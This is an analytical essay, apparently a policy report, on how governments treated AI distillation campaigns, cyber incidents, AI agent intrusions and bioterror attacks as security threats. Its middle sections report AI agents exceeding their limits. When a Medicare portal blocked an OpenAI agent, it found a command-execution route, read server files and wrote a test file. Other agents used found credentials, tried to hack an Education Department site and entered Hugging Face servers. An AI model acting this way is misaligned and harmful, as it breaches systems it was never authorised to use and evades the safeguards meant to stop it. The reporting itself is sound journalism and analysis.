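None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the foreign ministry also rejected them. Neither reply addresses the account records. The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a lawyer would probably also advise an innocent company facing possible sanctions not to comment.

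### What the accusers can prove

Anthropic has a fairly strong case that people at these companies were using Claude to train models. Several kinds of evidence supported this, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch models that quickly, but probably not through a network of fraudulent accounts that all asked about the same narrow abilities. Still, Anthropic published its conclusions but not its logs, so outsiders have difficulty checking them, much as they did with GTG-1002.

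The September advisory gives more detail about which models the companies used, and the agencies may have intelligence of their own. But the advisory repeats the 24-hour switch and cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, so the agencies' account is not fully independent of the industry's.

The evidence of Chinese state involvement is much weaker. The agencies judged that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. Awareness is also weak evidence of involvement, since officials in Beijing could have learned of the accusations from the news by September 2026.

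Much of this caution disappeared in the headlines. Kratsios had written about entities based in China, but Axios' headline, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, named the country itself as the accused, and the article called the actors "China-backed". Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, made the same change to the advisory's wording. This small change may matter a good deal, because people in the survey experiments judged hackers more harshly if the hackers had even loose ties to a foreign government.

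### Does copying shrink the American lead?

The agencies described the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to MeriTalk. Both statements describe a loss of relative advantage. A similar loss led players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game to consider sabotage before anybody had been hurt.

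The usual argument is that copying is shrinking the American lead, that open access to American AI helps China, and that the United States should therefore tighten its controls. The first claim depends on how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but the Just Security writer, who favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any particular laboratory.

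The published figures don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models. DeepSeek, whose success prompted the concern, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. It has reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that. However, a model learns most of its language and general knowledge from a mass of ordinary text, and can then learn to reason or use tools from a far smaller set of good examples, which the companies were seeking. Distillation could therefore explain much of how a Chinese model reasons but very little of its knowledge.

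The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. This criticism is hard to accept in full because some of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the first versions of V3 and R1. Those first versions cannot have learned from them, although later ones could have, and some of the GPT-4 models on the list were available early enough. The figure was misleading anyway because it covered only the final training run and not the research before it, as DeepSeek itself had explained.

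It is also not clear that the American lead is shrinking. Just Security cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited the same figure in testimony to the House committee. An average over several years can't show whether the gap is getting smaller. A steady lag is roughly what one would expect from companies that copy, since they can't query an American model until it comes out.

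This suggests that a company that must copy threatens American leadership less than one that has caught up by itself. Kratsios made a version of this point when he wrote that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. If he is right, blocking the fraudulent accounts would widen the gap again. Someone whose main fear was losing the race would have more reason to worry if Moonshot had built Kimi K3 without using Claude.

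I take little comfort from this, because a student model can move beyond its teacher's level by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, and so find solutions the teacher never wrote. Copying also saves a company money to spend elsewhere and lets it sell similar abilities cheaply. Just Security argues that this undercuts the revenue American developers rely on to fund their research.

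Copied models could also be more dangerous because, Anthropic argues, they are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model seven months behind the best one may be good enough for a terrorist. DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed malicious requests at a high rate in the American government's tests, which fits this argument but doesn't show that distillation was the cause, since a developer can neglect safety without copying anyone. A model without these safeguards would be just as dangerous if an American company released it.

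These cases do little to support the second step, that openness helps the rival. The companies queried closed commercial products, so they did not need American laboratories to publish research or release weights. Anthropic had already refused to sell its product in China. According to ASIS International, a House Foreign Affairs Committee report found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad even after American laboratories had tightened their rules. The obvious remedy is to check buyers more carefully, although this also makes the products more annoying for honest customers.

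Anthropic and other supporters of export controls connect distillation to chips. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) describes distillation as a way around the controls on advanced chips. Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls, but also argues that it strengthens the case for them, because large-scale copying requires advanced chips too. Both claims can be true, but the answers used for distillation come from computers that the American developer runs or rents, and a laboratory short of chips has the most to gain from using someone else's. Chip controls can limit the size of the model a Chinese company trains on those answers and the number of customers it serves, but they can't stop the company from sending questions to Claude.

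### What Washington did about it

The most direct proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a member of the House introduced on 15 April and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a week later. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who ran such campaigns and create a public list of attackers. The Commerce Department would then decide whether to add them to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it would leave the US government something to bargain with.

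President Trump has also ordered defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft or replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. In August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills to tighten export controls and track China's AI capabilities. Husted said China's strategy had never been to compete "but to steal and exploit", as IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports.

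A milder bill followed on 22 October. It would have the standards institute NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them. George Whitesides, one of its sponsors, argued that every month without theft is a month gained "to build the safeguards this technology needs" (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). He used the rivalry with China to justify buying time for safety, though people more often use it as a reason not to slow down.

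The administration has been much slower to take steps that would cost Chinese companies money. In mid-2026, it reportedly put off blacklisting DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that an interagency committee had approved the listing in 2025, before the American developers published their detailed accusations. By then, the Commerce Department had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

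New restrictions issued on 16 November concerned chips. A Commerce Department rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting chips to China, and should not be attributed to the distillation campaigns. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal led to a bipartisan push for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

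China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. Xi then gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

In the September advisory's most unusual measure, the agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. They said safety researchers should be told. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected will also get poor answers and have no way to find out. A company's own terms may well allow this, but an intelligence agency's recommendation of a secret penalty on suspicion alone goes some way beyond a normal commercial dispute, toward the exceptional measures that securitization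 theory describes.

### When Americans take from Americans

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 sets a higher maximum sentence for stealing trade secrets for a foreign state. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, while economic espionage carries up to 15. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

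Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that joins them into a supercomputer while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with ordinary trade-secret theft. Eleven months later they added charges of economic espionage, citing his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. A San Francisco jury convicted him of both in January 2026.

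The case of Anthony Levandowski, who also worked at Google, is a good comparison. He downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project shortly before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber in 2017 and settled for shares worth about $245 million. Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with trade-secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one count and received an 18-month sentence, but Trump pardoned him in 2021.

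Both engineers faced criminal charges, so American prosecutors do pursue theft that benefits a domestic rival. The foreign connection changed the offence, the maximum sentence and how people later used the case. Axios mentions the indictment of a former Google engineer as background to the White House's accusation against Chinese laboratories. Nobody treats the Levandowski case as evidence of a government campaign. The comparison is imperfect because the thefts were more than six years apart and AI chips matter more to an army than self-driving taxis do.

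When American AI laboratories accuse each other of stealing secrets, they usually go to civil court. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to obtain secrets about its models and data centres. OpenAI denied the allegation. If a laboratory in Beijing had hired the same employees, the US government would probably have become involved.

Americans have distilled each other's models too. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. They did this openly and limited Alpaca to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing products. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, while OpenAI said that testing competitors' models was standard practice. These cases involved far fewer exchanges than the foreign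 ones and no network of fraudulent accounts. A fair comparison would need an American company that used thousands of false identities to copy a competitor's model. I suspect that such a company would face a very large lawsuit, and perhaps a fraud prosecution, before the NSA became involved.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. By the next day, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which allegedly involved sending prohibited queries to a commercial product. If officials ranked incidents by damage to computer systems, the break-in would have worried them more. The accusation against Moonshot makes more sense if they were protecting the American lead in AI.

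### Whose data, and which law

The companies that warned about distillation have a commercial interest in doing so. They charge for models that compete with cheap or free Chinese ones, and Anthropic had supported chip controls long before it cited distillation as a reason for them. They can still be right, and the request data would support the same conclusions if Anthropic had no view on chips. The conflict of interest matters more for claims about how much of China's progress depends on copying, because those claims are harder to check and more useful to the companies.

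Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text and images from the internet, often without permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing them over this. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping the models' abilities out of China's military.

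The last of these is the strongest. It holds regardless of who behaved better, but only if the abilities actually reach the military. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts are good evidence of a route to the military, but not that distillation made the models more useful to it.

It is unclear whether distillation is theft under the law. A company that breaks another's terms of service has broken a private contract. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, since the owner gives them to anyone who asks. It says computer-fraud charges may fit better because of the false accounts, but any defendants in China would be out of reach. This helps explain why sanctions and export controls are attractive. The Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company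 threatens American interests to put it on the Entity List.

Critics of the model-theft bill object to basing federal sanctions on private terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that they also worry officials could put a company on the public list on the word of its American competitor. The critics would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report would easily meet that definition, but Alpaca would not. The critics would also require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and protect open-source development and safety research.

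## Cyber incidents that hit critical infrastructure and governments

An important victim can bring in the security agencies even if the attacker was a petty criminal or there was no attacker. When a fuel pipeline or an air-traffic network stops, millions of people notice within hours and want to know who did it. Most people never notice when a rival copies a company's AI model, and the company can carry on as before.

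American law gives critical infrastructure a special status. A 2001 statute defines it as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. A 2013 presidential directive divided it into 16 sectors, such as energy, finance, transport and water, and made a federal agency responsible for each. In 2022 Congress voted to make many companies in these sectors report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, whoever the attacker is. The list is partly a political choice, since the Department of Homeland Security extended it to election systems in January 2017, after Russia interfered in the presidential election.

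When a cyber incident hits a government body, the officials who judge it are also its victims. They hold the evidence, so they don't have to rely on a company's account. But they may have failed to notice the break-in, which would give them a reason to keep quiet.

### Five older cases

In November 2014 hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures, leaked its emails and later threatened cinemas that planned to show its comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea within four weeks. President Obama called the attack "cybervandalism" rather than an act of war, but imposed sanctions on North Korea in January 2015.

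Five months later, the government disclosed that hackers had stolen files from its personnel office, including background checks on about 21.5 million people. The Director of National Intelligence called China the leading suspect and admitted that American spies would have done the same given the chance. The administration never formally blamed China or imposed sanctions over the theft.

In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which companies and federal agencies used to manage their networks. In April 2021 President Biden imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats in response to both the hack and election interference. A month later he ordered stricter security rules for software that the government buys.

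Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down in May 2021 after a criminal gang, DarkSide, encrypted its business computers. Motorists emptied petrol stations across the Southeast, and the Transportation Department declared a regional emergency so that tanker drivers could work longer hours. Regulators soon required pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, and the Justice Department told prosecutors to coordinate ransomware cases centrally, much as they do terrorism cases.

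In 2023, Microsoft and allied governments exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. American agencies said the group had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied this.

| | Sony | Personnel records | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
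| Victim | Film studio | Federal government | Federal agencies and companies | Fuel supplier | Infrastructure operators |
| Lead agency | FBI | Personnel office and White House budget office | FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies | Energy Department | CISA, NSA and FBI |
| Legal instrument | Sanctions | None against the attacker | Sanctions, expulsions, purchasing rules | Emergency declaration, reporting order | Warrant to delete malware from private routers |
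| Party blamed | North Korea | Nobody formally | Russia | DarkSide | China |
| Action demanded | Punishment | Better security in government | Punishment and safer software | Incident reports and pursuit of gangs | Removal of the hackers |

The same president dealt with the Sony attack and the theft of the personnel office's records within a year, and he responded more strongly to the attack on Sony. An attack on the state is therefore not enough to provoke retaliation. Governments tolerate spying on each other, but not wrecking a company and threatening cinemas. China could also do far more than North Korea to hurt the United States in return.

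SolarWinds was espionage against the government too, and Biden still imposed sanctions for it. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, an article in *The National Interest*, helps to explain why. In December 2020, Trump, then in his last weeks in office, said that everything was "under control", while Biden promised to impose "substantial costs". The article also reports a survey of 2,500 Americans, in which about 42 percent most preferred a cyber or physical attack in return and 57 percent preferred something milder, usually sanctions. Biden's sanctions were therefore close to what the public wanted, although half the respondents had seen little or no news about the hack. When the survey described an in-person theft of personal data sponsored by Russia, more than two thirds wanted an offensive response.

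The Colonial Pipeline attack is the best evidence that the victim affects whether an incident is treated as a national-security threat. The attackers were criminals, and Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved. As Shandler and colleagues recount, some politicians criticized his administration for calling the attack merely criminal and wanted to treat it as cyberterrorism, while others thought the facts did not justify that label. The administration kept the criminal label but gave such cases nearly the same priority as terrorism. The shutdown also made the attack a subject of Biden's summit with Vladimir Putin a month later, where Biden handed him a list of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and said they should be off limits to attack.

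In these cases, the new domestic rules depended mostly on what was attacked. Fuel shortages led to rules for pipelines, and compromised software led to rules for software. Measures against another country required a state attacker and a president who thought the act went beyond ordinary spying. Volt Typhoon caused no visible damage, but American officials took it as seriously as they did because a foreign military rival had access to water and power systems, so their reaction can't be attributed to the victim or the attacker alone.

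### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The Australian case involved a government victim and a confirmed break-in, but no attacker in the usual sense. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI researchers had an internal model collect information on public medical spending. The model lacked the usual safeguards of a public release. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

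The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute. It then tried a portal that publishes figures on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. After the portal blocked several requests, the agent found it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

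OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact "low", and took the portal offline. They also told the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that handles cybersecurity. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September. By then a ministerial aide was worried that OpenAI might announce it first, and the agency's security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would not announce it alone.

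Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, during the UN General Assembly. He had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the transcript (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He set up a taskforce under his department that included the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator. He also referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and sought advice on whether to involve the police.

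The people dealing with the incident changed between the "low" rating and the "extreme concern", but the damage did not grow. On the day of the announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles still called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that his colleagues had seen "a technical situation" and so had contacted technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The security team at Services Australia approached it in much the same way and had not thought to call the AI Safety Institute. This is close to what Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification. Once ministers took over, the question became whether a foreign company could enter a government system and say nothing for three months.

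Much of the political damage came from the delay. Kwon apologised to the committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. He also confirmed that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

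In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* lists mandatory standards for developers, a new regulator that can test models and penalise companies, and deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty, although Albanese had said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

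### American agents on American government sites

A day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The agents had used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, one agent reached the census data with login details it had found online, and others posted SEC data on a forum. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August of accidental intrusions of this kind.

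Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude, unsuccessful hack of the Education Department's civil rights website. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) adds that Transluce saw further "rogue activity" aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at sites in five states, including California and Texas. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI.

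The SEC said it knew of no access to non-public information, the Commerce Department said the census data was public, and the Education Department said it found no effect on its systems. OpenAI said that none of the incidents amounted to a breach. That fairly describes the results, but an agent still tried to break into a civil rights office, and a more capable one might have succeeded.

### Why neither government found a rival

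At the New York press conference, a journalist asked Albanese whether the AI had started this itself or whether "a state actor" was behind it, although he had already explained that the work began with OpenAI's own research team. The developer's admission settled the question of a foreign culprit, as it had after the Hugging Face intrusion. The unattributed activity that Transluce found is a better test of whether officials blame foreign states, because nobody has publicly admitted to all of it. No American official is known to have blamed one for that activity, but it also did no known damage.

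OpenAI is a foreign company, but it comes from an ally, and Canberra wants American AI companies to invest in research in Australia. The two governments already disagreed about Australia's social media rules, a dispute that Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives as background to the breach. Albanese met Trump in New York the night before revealing the breach and would not say whether he had raised it with him, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. His refusal to answer suggests that he was not looking for a quarrel with Washington.

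Australia's treatment of DeepSeek suggests how much the country of origin mattered. In February 2025 Canberra banned the Chinese company's products from government devices on security grounds, without accusing it of breaking into anything. When OpenAI's agent did break into a government server, the government responded with a review and a law for all developers. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent came in from outside and removing ChatGPT from officials' laptops would not have stopped it. Still, if a DeepSeek agent had written a file to a Medicare server, the government would very likely have done more than discuss reporting deadlines.

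Albanese instead presented the breach as a danger other countries shared. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that he treated the news from the United States as further proof that international rules were needed. That week, Australia had joined more than 20 countries in calling for global AI standards, while Trump used his own UN speech to attack calls to slow AI down. The breach was convenient for an argument Albanese was already making, and reporters asked about the timing. But he had learned of the breach only the previous weekend, and the documents show officials hurrying because OpenAI might go public with it.

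The argument that restraint helps China is also less persuasive in Australia, which has no company close to the frontier of AI and so gives up little by regulating the companies that are. In the United States, the same rules would apply to the companies that officials want to win the race.

### Alarm before anyone attacks

Volt Typhoon worried American officials because of what the hackers might do later, and in 2026 some AI models caused a similar worry with no hackers involved. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The Trump administration had scrapped earlier security reviews of AI, but it changed course after that judgment, according to TechTarget's *News brief* from May. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would now test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cyber risks before public release,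 with some of the tests in classified settings. It was unclear what standards the center would apply.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the same problem in August, when the company said it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its first model to reach that level. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

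These decisions depended on what a model could do, regardless of who might use it, so a capability is much easier to present as a shared hazard than a break-in is. But a government also has reasons to keep the best models at home, since a tool that finds flaws in American banks will also find them in a rival's ministries.

The October 2026 flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, showed how the same discovery can help both defenders and attackers. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an opinion piece that draws on press reports, says the security firm Calif found one critical flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found two. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Calif used it for defence, but attackers could use the same flaws to take over servers. CISA, the FBI and the NSA told organisations to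 install the fixes immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

Speed matters because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Google warned in November that hackers were using AI to study software updates, work out what they repaired, and build attacks for machines that had not yet installed them. Australia's home affairs minister said the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. He gave no source in the press report, and the figure is probably an average over very different flaws. An administrator who believes it will still install fixes before testing them.

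### The outages of November 2026

On Thursday 12 November a Microsoft failure cut off email for many companies. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for about four and a half hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. International Business Times UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026) reports that instability had reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct long-distance air traffic. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt, according to International Business Times UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down*. On Monday a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed banking transactions, and United Airlines also had a failure. On Tuesday failures hit Apple, Marriott and the NSA's classified internal network.

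The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, flatly denied that the outages were a cyberattack or the coordinated work of another country. He blamed the rush to repair and upgrade old systems. He was more careful in a television interview, saying officials saw no "indicia" of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Clayton traced the NSA's failure to fixes for the PHP flaw. Trump told reporters, "It's fine," and Secretary of State Marco Rubio ruled out hackers, criminals and other nations based on the available evidence.

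Many people did not believe them. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest "in the history of the world". Republican Representative Mike Lawler demanded an immediate briefing for Congress. A summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting, *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), describes people in the United States and Britain buying generators and emergency supplies.

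In securitization theory, someone in authority declares the threat. In November, those in authority denied that there was a threat, but part of the audience claimed there was one anyway. Officials seem to expect this reaction. When an FAA system failed in January 2023, the White House also began by saying that there was no evidence of a cyberattack, according to AP's *Air travel across US thrown into chaos after computer outage*. By 2026, AI was also under suspicion. A reporter asked California's governor whether AI was going rogue, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had to say that the FAA's new AI tool had played no part.

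Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies could rule out an attack when they didn't know the cause. His objection is strong against a flat denial made on the first morning, but weaker against a statement that investigators have found no sign of an attack, because they can rule out some causes before they settle on one. The FAA had traced the excessive traffic to two likely sites, in Texas and Arkansas, and a contractor was replacing equipment at the Arkansas site. But the agency's explanation changed from copper wire to a vendor, a network and a router, and four days after the halt Duffy said, "The root cause of what happened, we don't have clarity yet."

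T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared cause, such as a common supplier, an update or AI. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because large companies have outages all the time and journalists were looking for more of them after the FAA's failure. A shared cause also need not be hostile. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, thought AI was finding flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to fix many systems at once, which strained all of them. Sarah Kreps, whose survey on cyberattacks compared deaths with financial losses, told ABC News that she was "fairly confident" in the same explanation. Others quoted in its article *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* found it plausible but unproven, since the companies had released so little information.

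If Warner and Kreps are right, AI contributed to the outages by helping defenders find more flaws than they could safely repair, not by attacking systems or escaping human control. A government could treat that as an engineering problem and respond with slower updates and better testing. But it may also become a security problem because, as Rogers pointed out, if a small human error can ground the country's aircraft, a hostile government that was watching now knows roughly how little it would take to do the same.

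## Biological attacks and AI biological capability

An outbreak of disease can look the same whether it began with careless cooking, deliberate contamination or a laboratory leak, so officials may have to respond before they know whether anyone intended it. They have faced this problem with disease for much longer than with AI. In three groups of attacks between 1984 and 2001, the attackers were all trying to infect strangers, but the responses were very different.

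In 1984 the leaders of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in salad bars at ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles, giving 751 people food poisoning. They wanted to make residents too ill to vote in a county election. State health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A year later the commune's guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, publicly accused his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, of the poisoning, and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. She pleaded guilty in 1986 and went to prison.

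Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, was far more ambitious but far less successful with biological weapons. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, describes attempts from 1990 onwards to release botulinum toxin and anthrax in central Tokyo. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failures, despite the group's money and scientific expertise. During one attempt in 1993, local environmental officials registered 41 complaints about smells in a day and asked to inspect the group's building, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. Members refused, and the officials found no apparent danger beyond the odour. Investigators learned about the anthrax only after the group had turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

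Six years later, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The first postmark was 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

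| | Oregon salmonella | Aum Shinrikyo | Anthrax letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Leaders of a commune | A religious group | An Army scientist, according to the FBI |
| Date | August to October 1984 | 1990 to 1995 | September and October 2001 |
| Victims | 751 ill, none dead | No known victims of the germs; sarin killed 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and several more in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 | 22 ill, five of whom died |
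| Time to attribution | About a year | Years for the germs, days for the subway attack | Seven years, and still disputed |
| Lead agency | Health officials, then police | Environmental officials, then police | FBI and postal inspectors |
| Government response | Prosecutions | Prosecutions, loss of the group's legal status, later surveillance | Prosecution planned, new laws, stockpiles, laboratories and billions of dollars |

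The Oregon attack made about 34 times as many people ill as the letters did but changed almost nothing in national policy, so the number of victims can't explain the difference in response. Deaths probably explain part of it, as the survey experiments would suggest, and so does the type of germ. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* excludes the Oregon case from its main list because salmonella has no potential for biological warfare and the attackers only wanted to incapacitate people for a short time. Timing may also have mattered, because the letters reached the Senate about a week after the United States began bombing Afghanistan. Comparing three cases can't separate these causes.

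After Aum killed people in Tokyo with sarin, a weapon of mass destruction, the Japanese government relied mostly on the courts. An existing law provided an exceptional power to ban the group as subversive, but the commission in charge declined to use it in 1997. The comparison with biological attacks is loose because sarin is a chemical weapon.

### How the letters changed biodefence

American spending on biological defence rose within months, long before anybody knew who had sent the letters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) puts the total at $1.33 billion in fiscal year 2001, $4.97 billion in 2002 and $7.21 billion in 2004. The health department's funding grew fastest, from $324 million to $2.98 billion in one year. *Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear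 Weapons* claims that the budget was nearly 11 times larger 13 years after the attacks, about twice the growth the Center's figures imply. The two sources probably use different baselines, since the Center's 2001 total includes $734 million of military spending.

In June 2002 President Bush signed a $4.6 billion bioterrorism act. Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002) lists $640 million of this for smallpox vaccine, although no smallpox attack had occurred. Annual funding for the national stockpile of medicines had already risen from $50 million to $644 million. Anthony Fauci, the head of the government's infectious-disease institute, wrote in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002) that the institute's proposed budget increase for 2003 was the largest for any institute in NIH history.

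The 2002 act also tightened the rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous germs and toxins. Since 1996, only laboratories that sent or received these agents had needed to register. The act required every laboratory that held one to register, and staff with access needed a government background check. These rules applied to American scientists too. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 had already barred most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism from handling select agents.

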